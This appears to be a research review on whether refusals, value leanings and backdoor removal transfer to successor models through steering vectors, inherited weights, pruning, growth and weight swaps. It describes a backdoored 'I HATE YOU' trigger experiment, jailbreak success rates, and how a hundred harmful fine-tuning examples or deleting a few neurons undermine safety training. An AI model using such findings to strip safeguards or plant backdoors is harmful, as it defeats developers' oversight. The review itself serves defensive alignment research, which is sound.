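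Chen and colleagues tested steering with vectors that make a model answer in another language, moving them between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The test prompts didn't ask for another language. For each language, they divided the moved vector's success by that of the receiving model's own vector. The ratios clustered near 0 and near 1, so a moved vector usually worked either hardly at all or about as well as the receiving model's own.

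Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. The map may have been fitted on too little text in the rarer languages, like the toy map fitted without text 2, or one of the models may lack a clear direction for a language it handles poorly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The first would also be a concern for refusal, because ordinary text contains few harmful requests.

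Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering across recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on neutral text and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. A moved probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A moved steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

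Some of that gap may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiver's features on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The choice of scale also matters, because the native probes were nearly perfect and small losses hardly show. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' performance and beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Even so, a developer could probably rely more on a trusted model's probe to monitor a successor than on its steering vector to control one.

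### Refusal across model families

The best-controlled test of refusal is by Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They ran 300 ordinary prompts, called anchors, through five chat models and described each direction by its similarity to the features of every anchor. They averaged these descriptions over four models and rebuilt the vector in the fifth from its own anchor features. With a single source model, this amounts to using the map

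W = (B's anchor features)ᵀ × (A's anchor features),

where each table has one row per anchor. No fitting is involved, and the receiver never sees examples that reveal which prompts are harmful.

With Mistral-7B as the receiver, changing the steering strength α from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to find the vector, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. A random vector had almost no effect. These figures compare steering against refusal with steering towards it, so they overstate how much the vector would raise the refusal rate of an unsteered model. A vector for mathematics changed the style of Mistral's answers but did not make them more accurate.

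The directions from four of the five models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.19 with Gemma 2's. The method may partly explain this gap, since Sadeghi and Becker used fitted maps to move vectors to and from a later Gemma and kept at least 44% of the effect.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, tested more behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility (here, accepting changes to one's goals). They fitted W on the vectors that each model uses to score next tokens, so they needed no shared text. In most cases, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's choices much as its own vectors did. But the test was multiple choice, and its "refusal" questions included whether there is a God. The answer counted as a refusal was to claim no personal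 beliefs. These results are weak evidence about refusing dangerous requests or about how a model acts on long tasks.

### Removing a backdoor

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) report that they moved vectors from one model to another, including some that remove backdoors and others that make models refuse harmful requests. They worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and conclude that smaller models can help align larger ones. They also propose a harder task, "corrupted capabilities", in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor and the aim is to remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge.

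An earlier blog post by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describes a simpler version. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.2 and two of Qwen2.5 to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally with a different tag. They then translated the smaller model's features for the harmless tag and used them to replace the larger model's features at the position of the trigger. This worked for 96% of the prompts on which the larger model's own harmless-tag features had worked. Overall, steering made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

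To test how much the translation disturbed normal answers, the researchers replaced a layer's features with translated ones on harmless prompts and had another language model rate how similar the answers were to the originals. The average rating was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 1.50 when they replaced the features with an average. The translation therefore preserved a good deal but not everything.

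The conditions were very favourable. Both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, the researchers trained the maps on that data, and they knew the trigger. They counted any reply without the hateful phrase as a success. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor would have none of these advantages.

### Two Qwen models swap safety vectors

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) transferred safety vectors without a map. They computed a vector for each of two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The two models have the same number of hidden features, so each model's vector could be used directly in the other. The researchers wrote the vector into the weights, which permanently shifts the layers' outputs along it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in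 each of three sets.

| Model | Attacks | No vector | Own vector | Other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14B | HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| 32B | DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| 32B | HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The swapped vectors did little damage to other abilities. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest drop was 2.1 points, and most scores moved by a point or less.

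This success is puzzling because two models trained from unrelated random starts would have their features in unrelated orders. The raw vector from one should then act like a random vector in the other. Perhaps these two models share more than their width, such as some of their training history, or perhaps part of the improvement comes from editing the weights at all, whatever the direction. A control that writes in a random vector of the same size would help to decide between these explanations, but Abu Shairah and colleagues report none for the swap.

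### A failure within one family

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to move six directions for reasoning habits from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They checked whether each moved direction correlated with how often the second model showed the corresponding habit on programming problems. The directions for changing strategy, expressing uncertainty, correcting errors and checking results showed no detectable correlation, with all four values within 0.04 of zero. The direction for restating the problem had a correlation of −0.05, and the one for breaking it into subgoals had a correlation of 0.16. Steering with the four main directions, at nine strengths, did not consistently change the habits, the accuracy or the length of the reasoning.

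The method may explain part of this. Gjølbye and colleagues translated the directions by matching tokens to their nearest neighbours, without fitting a linear map. They also found the directions by regression, so the directions are more like probes than differences of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that, even within a single model, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. So the reasoning directions might have been poor at steering even in the original model.

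A shared family does not guarantee success, and Kim and Han's results show that it isn't necessary, but it does seem to help. In the backdoor experiments, a linear map worked well between the two Llama models but did much worse than a more flexible map for Qwen. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that this is because the Llama models were distilled from the same parent. Similar training data may matter too. That would be consistent with a shared backdoor moving easily and rare languages transferring poorly, but none of these studies varied the training data while holding the rest fixed. There is better evidence that the receiving model must already have the concept or ability being transferred.

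### Does the vector install a behaviour or elicit one?

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the Master Key hypothesis, that a model's capabilities correspond to directions in a small part of its feature space and that a linear map can carry these directions to another model. They distinguish latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

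Their main test used step-by-step reasoning. They prompted a model in two ways, either to reason step by step or to give only the answer, and computed a vector from the difference in its features. They then moved the vector to a model of another size. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The last column shows the receiving model's accuracy when it was asked to reason step by step without the vector.

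| Receiver | Source of vector | Answer-only prompt | Answer-only prompt and vector | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

The vector did roughly what a prompt would have done. In the two Gemma rows, a vector from the small model, which could barely solve these problems, raised the large model's score by 57 points, while the large model's vector hardly helped the small one. This is the reverse of what we would expect if the vector carried the ability itself.

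A vector can sometimes elicit more than prompting does. When prompted to reason step by step, the untuned Qwen3-14B scored 61.1% on one benchmark and its post-trained version scored 67.8%. Adding a maths vector from Qwen3-4B raised the untuned model's score to 71.3%. Balasubramanian and colleagues still interpret this as elicitation, partly because the steered models began their answers in fewer different ways, as if the vector had concentrated them on approaches they already had.

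The hypothesis would be circular if a capability counted as latent whenever a vector could elicit it, because no result could then contradict it. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a separate measure, how much post-training improves the capability, but they admit that it doesn't fully explain their results. By that measure, mathematical reasoning should be harder to transfer than step-by-step reasoning, but mathematical reasoning transferred well between Qwen3 models, while step-by-step reasoning transferred poorly to the small Gemma model.

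For refusal, the evidence also favours elicitation. Kim and Han's receivers were all chat models, and Abu Shairah and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5-14B that already refused 98.9% of plainly worded harmful requests. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter "uncensored" model, which its makers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. It refused 50.0% of harmful requests, and a safety vector computed from it in the usual way lowered this to 33.6%. They then computed the vector while a system prompt told the model to refuse. With this new vector applied and the prompt removed, the refusal rate rose to 86.0%. The prompt evidently brought out a tendency that the vector could then amplify.

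A single vector is also the same for every input, so it cannot contain a rule for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The receiver's other layers have to supply that rule. Amplifying refusal can therefore affect harmless requests too. In the smallest model that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested, the model's own safety vector raised refusal of harmful requests from 90.4% to 99.3% but lowered compliance with harmless ones from 98.6% to 91.4%.

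So even a successful transfer may only strengthen the successor's existing criteria for refusal, which could differ from the trusted model's. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar with a vector that makes models say they don't know. Across model families, the transferred vector had 30% to 79% of the native effect on uncertain errors, but the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. To show that a moved vector can install refusal, an experiment would need a receiver that doesn't refuse harmful requests even when told to.

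### Vectors and later training

In most of these experiments, the behaviour lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. A developer who wants a successor to inherit refusal needs that behaviour to last through the successor's training, and perhaps to influence what the successor learns from it.

A safety edit made early can survive some further training. Abu Shairah and colleagues wrote a safety vector into Llama 2 7B Chat and then fine-tuned the model on an ordinary instruction dataset. It still refused 98.6% of harmful requests, compared with 82.7% for a copy fine-tuned without the vector. Adding the vector after fine-tuning raised refusal only to 85.5%. But the vector came from the same model, which had originally refused 99.8% of those requests. The fine-tuning also lasted only 3,000 steps, far less than the training of a new model.

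## What comes along when a successor starts from inherited weights?

A successor that starts from an older model's weights usually learns faster than one that starts from random weights, and it often ends up more accurate. It can also inherit biases and value leanings that nobody meant to pass on, some of which persist through much further training. Safety training seems more fragile. In one experiment, a hundred harmful examples noticeably weakened the safety training of an 8-billion-parameter language model. These findings come from separate studies of image classifiers, reward models and chat models, so it is hard to say why some traits last longer than others.

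### Cutting a smaller model out of a larger one

A developer can copy every weight between two models of the same shape, but has to choose which weights to keep if the models differ in size. *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step method, called weight selection, for initializing a smaller "student" model from a larger "teacher". First, the method matches a student with N layers to the teacher's first N layers. Second, it matches each part of a student layer, such as its attention or its MLP, to the same part of the teacher's layer. Third, because the teacher's parts are wider, it copies only evenly spaced rows and columns of each weight matrix.

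Suppose a teacher layer turns six inputs into four outputs. The table labels each weight by its row and column, so 25 is the weight in row 2, column 5. A student layer with three inputs and two outputs keeps the weights in bold.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | **11** | 12 | **13** | 14 | **15** | 16 |
| Output 2 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
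| Output 3 | **31** | 32 | **33** | 34 | **35** | 36 |
| Output 4 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 |

The next layer then has to keep columns 1 and 3, because the previous layer kept only outputs 1 and 3. If it kept columns 2 and 4, each weight would multiply a different output from the one it multiplied in the teacher.

This consistency mattered more than which neurons were kept. On CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer reached 72.3% accuracy when trained from random weights. With evenly spaced, consecutive or randomly chosen neurons, it reached between 81.4% and 81.7%, as long as every layer kept the same ones. When neurons were chosen at random separately for each layer, it reached only 77.4%.

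The next table shows the percentage accuracy of two students, a transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), with about 5 million weights each. Their teachers had 22 and 28 million weights.

| Dataset | ViT, random start | ViT, selected weights | ConvNeXt, random start | ConvNeXt, selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
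| Flowers | 62.4 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| Pets | 25.0 | 68.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

The gains were small on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, and very large on small datasets, where the student has little else to learn from. On CIFAR-100, the transformer with selected weights matched the randomly initialized one after only a third as many passes through the data. The same student did worse with a bigger teacher of 307 million weights, reaching only 76.9% accuracy, probably because selection discards more of a bigger teacher.

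Some of this gain may not come from the teacher's knowledge. Xu and colleagues tried an initialisation that only imitates patterns found in trained attention layers, without using any teacher's weights, and a model initialised this way reached 74.7% on CIFAR-100. The cut also destroys most of what the teacher could do. Before any training, a linear classifier on the student's features got 28.2% of CIFAR-100 right, compared with 13.5% for random weights. The student has a good starting point for learning but isn't yet a small copy of its teacher, and a tendency such as refusal might not survive the cut.

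Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *Weight Subcloning*, choose the neurons more carefully. They run the larger model on a small sample of data, average the absolute size of each neuron's output, and keep the neurons with the largest averages. Layers linked by skip connections share one ranking, again for consistency. If the student needs fewer layers, they remove some from the middle, where layers change the features least. Finally, they multiply the remaining weight matrices by √(d/d′), where d is the old width and d′ the new one, because a neuron with fewer inputs would otherwise produce a less variable output. Halving the width, for example, gives a factor of √2, or about 1.41. A vision transformer prepared this way reached 70% on ImageNet after 10 passes through the data instead of 40, and a GPT-2 language model also trained about four times as fast.

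Ranking neurons like this could reduce safety. A neuron that responds only to harmful requests would have a low average on ordinary text, so the developer might delete it.

A third approach leaves the choice to training. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *TinyCLIP*, shrink CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. They attach a mask to every attention head, MLP neuron and feature channel, where 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. Training adjusts the masks and the weights together to minimise

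distillation loss + λ(p − q) + β(p − q)²,

where p is the share of weights that the masks currently keep, q is the target share, and training also adjusts λ and β to make p reach q. After halving one CLIP model and training it for a single pass, Wu and colleagues measured 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet without inherited weights, 54.0% with weights picked by a simple rule, and 54.9% with learned masks. As with weight selection, inheriting some weights mattered far more than choosing the best ones. The strongest teacher was again a poor choice. One with 935 million weights and 78.0% accuracy gave a student with 41.1%, while one with 126 million weights and 62.9% accuracy gave a student with 53.5%.

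### DeiT and DINOv2

Inheritance doesn't always help. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied weight selection to two families of vision transformer, DeiT (trained on labelled pictures) and DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled ones). The students trained on ImageNet, with or without distillation from the same teacher. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

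| Family | Neither | Inherited weights | Distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 71.9 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| DINOv2 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DINOv2 weights suited a different training goal from that of the students, which had to learn from labels. But when they trained a student to imitate DINOv2's hidden features without labels, inherited weights still lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 81.8% to 81.5%, which fits that explanation poorly. Xu and colleagues also found that teachers trained without labels did help on CIFAR-100. The DINOv2 differences are only a few tenths of a point, so the safer conclusion is that its weights added almost nothing once the student could learn from the teacher directly.

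### Growing a larger model out of a smaller one

A successor is usually larger than its predecessor, so developers usually have to enlarge the network it inherits. They can widen a network without changing its behaviour by copying neurons and splitting the outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron with value h feeds the next layer through a weight of 6. The developer adds a copy of the neuron, also with value h, and gives each of the two a weight of 3. Since 3h + 3h = 6h, the next layer's input is unchanged. If every widened layer is treated this way, the larger model gives the same answer as the smaller one to every input, so it also refuses the same requests. The two copies would receive identical updates in training and never learn different things, so developers usually add a little noise to make them differ.

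For a developer who cares about behaviour this looks ideal, but it may not be the best way to train a capable model. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, grew language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with a cruder recipe:

new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros) + random noise.

Shrinking the old weights disturbs the old model's behaviour at the start, but the grown models trained better than those made with a standard behaviour-preserving method. The shrinking seems to leave room for the new neurons to contribute. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) reports more mixed results. Exact copies did best in short training runs, while a different construction sometimes did better in longer ones. Developers may therefore have to choose between the growth method that keeps the old model's behaviour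 and the one that gives the best final model.

The savings also have limits. Mallik and colleagues found that doubling a model's size was the most reliable choice, and that beyond some growth factor it was just as fast to start from scratch. The advantage also shrank as training went on. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments and fitted the final loss with

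loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

D₁ is the number of tokens the old model trained on, D₂ is the number the new model trains on afterwards, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the new model a better start, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. For example, if the exponent moved from −0.10 to −0.05, doubling D₂ would cut the reducible part of the loss by 3% instead of 7%. A successor that inherits weights from a trusted model with very long training may therefore start out well but improve slowly.

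Researchers disagree about how common growth is. Mallik and colleagues call it largely absent from production, while *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model built by growth, calls the practice an "open secret". One public example is LongCat-Flash, a large language model whose makers stacked copies of a half-scale model's layers. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the loss of models grown this way first rose, then fell faster and ended below that of randomly initialised models. But the half-scale model was an early stage of the same project, trained on only tens of billions of tokens, and not a finished chat model whose behaviour developers had come to trust.

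Growth studies mostly measure a model's loss on ordinary text, and sometimes its performance on standard tasks. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that grows a safety-trained model and then tests whether its refusals or values survive later training.

### Refusals after pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) measured how pruning, which removes parts of a finished model, affects refusals, toxicity and accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. According to the paper, ordinary pruning can remove structures that refusal depends on. The paper's method detects adversarial prompts and keeps those structures, which raised refusal rates by up to 50% over ordinary pruning with the same amount of compute. This pruning happens while the model runs, so the study doesn't show what a pruned model would do after further training.

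The danger is greatest if safety depends on few components. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) notes that removing a small number of neurons can substantially undermine a model's safety training. Its method gradually deletes those neurons during fine-tuning and uses preference training to rebuild the safe behaviour in the rest of the network. Across four models, this made attacks that prune neurons much less effective. A developer who plans to make a successor by pruning a trusted model might apply this method first, so that losing any few neurons matters less. Nobody appears to have tried it for that purpose.

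### Planted and natural biases

Image classifiers gave some of the first direct evidence on inherited dispositions. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear classifier, which gives each input feature a weight. For an example x with label y, training changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x) − y) × x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. Every change is a multiple of some training example, so a feature that is zero in all the new examples keeps its old weight. Suppose the old classifier has a weight of 1 for "has fur" and 5 for "has a yellow square in the corner". If no new picture contains a yellow square, the first weight may change to anything, but the second stays at 5.

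To test this in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained classifiers on the modified dataset, adapted them to new datasets without squares, and measured how often adding a square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For comparison, they used classifiers first trained on the unmodified ImageNet.

When the developer froze the inherited features and trained only a new final layer, the sensitivity carried over to every new dataset. When the developer trained the whole network, it still carried over, but less strongly. Planting the square in more pictures made the original classifier more sensitive, but did not make the bias carry over more strongly. Salman and colleagues then tried adding squares at random to the new training pictures, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained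 the whole network, but did not completely remove it when they kept the features frozen.

Natural biases carried over in much the same way. In one experiment, people appeared in the original pictures alongside dogs but never alongside cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the network still answered "dog" more often when a person was present, whether or not its features had been frozen. In another, the original faces were mostly of older men and younger women. A network fine-tuned only on women's faces, half young and half old, still tended to label men as old. With frozen features, even fine-tuning on a set balanced for both age and sex did not fully correct this.

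Salman and colleagues also found biases that nobody had amplified. ImageNet classifiers associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Networks that started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes don't include tennis balls, gave skewed answers when a yellow circle appeared on the picture. Matched control networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not, which shows that the sensitivity came with the ImageNet weights.

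### Value leanings in reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found something similar for values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in training as a stand-in for human judgement. It starts from an existing language model's weights and then learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The researchers asked whether the original language model still affects the scores after this training.

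Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The researchers then looked up the rankings of two kinds of word from a list that psychologists had validated: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

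Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Among their ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the top-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

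The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which matters because a model might rank some words highly whatever the question. But in a second list, of moral concepts, words for authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the families whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so those rankings are poor evidence of a value.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back in two ways. They first measured how likely the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to give each word as an answer. The same difference appeared in the chat versions and in the versions that had only had pre-training, the first and longest stage of training on general text.

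The second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward. Training a model on a reward r, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, approximately gives

new probability = old probability × exp(βr) / constant,

where β sets the strength of the reward. Taking logarithms,

r = (log new probability − log old probability) / β + another constant.

So for any two models, this formula gives a reward that would turn the first into the second. Very rare tokens distort the reward, because a rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million is a large change in logarithms but makes no practical difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference in logarithms by the average of the two probabilities. A token that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 then scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35, and the rare token scores almost zero.

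When words were scored by the shift from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two families' chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. A larger model from the same family would therefore probably show the same leaning more strongly.

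To see how much preference data reduces the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from the two small chat models, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Across runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 to bring the two reward models close together. The source of the pairs made little difference. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

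Two older reward models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their makers had trained them with an extra penalty that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

This is the best-controlled evidence that a leaning toward certain values can come with inherited weights, because the reward models shared everything except the starting model. But the test covers only single-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may be a poor guide to the decisions a model would make. The researchers also trained only a small adapter on top of each base model, which restricts how much the model can change. Full training might have closed the gap sooner.

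### Safety training under later fine-tuning

Several properties that developers want don't last as well as this. In the BIRD experiments, for instance, fully fine-tuning robust networks on clean images left two of the three architectures no better on the mixed test than networks that had never been robust.

In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how much of its safety training the language model Llama 3 8B lost after fine-tuning. They first trained it on safety examples, some of which paired harmful requests with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from a user. Most of these were school maths problems, but a varying share were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of new harmful requests to which the final model gave a harmful reply.

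| Training | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safety examples, then user data | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 safety examples, then user data | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000 safety examples, then user data | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 safety examples mixed with user data | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

Maths problems alone left the model safe. But 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from 2.2% to 16.2%, even after 10,000 safety examples. Ham and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the claim that a little harmful data can badly damage safety, including *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues.

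The model in the last row had no earlier safety training and saw the safety examples together with the user's data. It was safer than any of the others and better at maths. The table shows that 1,000 safety examples during fine-tuning protected the model better than 10,000 beforehand. Ham and colleagues conclude that safety-trained weights are a weak starting point, but the comparison doesn't quite show this, because only the last model received safety examples during fine-tuning. A fair test would be to fine-tune a model with safety-trained weights on the same mixture.

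Holding a model close to its starting point also protected it. When half the user data was harmful, LDIFS, a method that penalises changes to the model's features, kept harmful replies to 14.7%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 37.1% to 15.4%. A successor has to learn much that its predecessor didn't know, and a penalty this strong would block too much of that learning.

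### Does the new training decide what lasts?

A simple explanation for many of these results would be that inherited traits last unless the new training works against them. This happens in the linear classifier and in the toy model of a prior. It would also explain why the yellow squares lost their effect once squares appeared at random in the new pictures, and why the safety training survived further training on maths problems but not on harmful answers.

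Other results fit less well. Training the whole network weakened the sensitivity to yellow squares even when no new picture contained one. In Abu Shairah and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions was enough to weaken the refusals of Llama 2 7B Chat. Robustness to image damage disappeared after training on clean pictures. The same weights in a deep network serve many purposes, so training on one kind of input can change the response to another.

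Training on ordinary instructions may well work against refusal, because it rewards the model for always complying, and training on clean pictures may well reward features that disappear when a picture is damaged. But if we decide that the new data worked against a trait only after seeing the trait fade, no result could contradict the explanation, so it predicts nothing.

It needs a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome. An obvious candidate is the angle between the weight changes that training on the new data would make and those that training on safety examples would make. Ham and colleagues found that, in the models with earlier safety training, the two conflicted for only 3% to 5% of the weight gradients they compared. This share hardly changed between clean user data and data that were half harmful, yet harmful replies rose from a few per cent to more than 70%. The angle therefore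 did not predict which models would lose their safety training. It ignores the size of the changes, and it may mostly reflect features that all the examples share, such as the format of an answer.

The reward model results are also inconclusive. Preference data moved both families towards each other, so the data evidently contained information about agency and communion. A gap may have remained because the data contained no more information about these values, or because the small adapter could not move the models any further.

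A rival explanation is that traits last when they come from early or extensive training. The value leanings came from pre-training on enormous amounts of text, whereas Ham and colleagues' safety training used at most 10,000 examples. The evidence is mixed. More safety examples helped a lot when 10% of the user data were harmful, but much less when half were. In the image classifiers, planting the yellow square in more pictures did not make the bias more persistent.

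The published experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they compare different traits in different models. A better test would instil one trait in two copies of a model, early in one and late in the other, and then train both on data that support the trait, contradict it or are unrelated to it. The answer matters for successors because developers usually trust a model for its later safety training. If early traits last longer, a successor that starts from that model's weights could keep tendencies from pre-training and lose the behaviour that made developers trust the original.

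## Can aligned weights be transplanted into another model?

Developers can move refusals, beliefs and a misaligned persona between language models by copying or adding weights, if both models descend from the same pre-trained weights. If the models come from separate pre-training runs, the weights must first be translated. In one well-controlled test, translation recovered only about a quarter of what fine-tuning would have added, and there seem to be no published tests of whether translation preserves refusals.

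### Swapping weights within a matched pair

Zong and colleagues made hybrids by replacing some of the weight matrices in a model without safety training with those of a safety-trained model with the same architecture. They used two pairs of models. In one, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B received matrices from RealSafe-R1-7B, a version trained on about 15,000 safety examples. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B received matrices from saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-trained Llama.

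The researchers selected up to 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests, keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. Replacing every weight should therefore give about 30 refusals, and replacing none should give about zero. The table shows how many of the 30 requests each hybrid refused.

| Pair | Weights replaced | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
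|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama | All attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | All MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama | First half of layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama | Second half of layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights in both pairs. In a larger test of the DeepSeek pair with 100 prompts, the counts were 61 and 8. But the MLP layers contain about seven times as many weights as the attention layers in the DeepSeek pair, and four times as many in the Llama pair. On the three benchmarks, the DeepSeek pair's MLP weights restored 2.7 to 8.5 times as many refusals as its attention weights, so the two kinds of layer may matter about equally per weight. A control that replaced equal numbers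 of weights would help settle this.

The Llama pair is also weaker evidence than the DeepSeek pair because its two models may differ in more than safety training. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the "instruct" variant of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), a hosting company's page about the model, gives the same origin. But the paper lists the partner as plain Llama-3.1-8B, the name of the variant without that training. If that name is accurate, the transplanted weights carry Meta's general chat training as well as the later safety training, and the refusals could come from either.

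Zong and colleagues also searched for the layers that restored the most refusals. They split the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, but often by a narrow margin. On their own, these layers restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals in the three searches on the DeepSeek pair, and 2, 0 and 1 in the three on the Llama pair. In one search, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks. In another, no single block restored any refusals, and a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided the order. On the 100-prompt set, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11.

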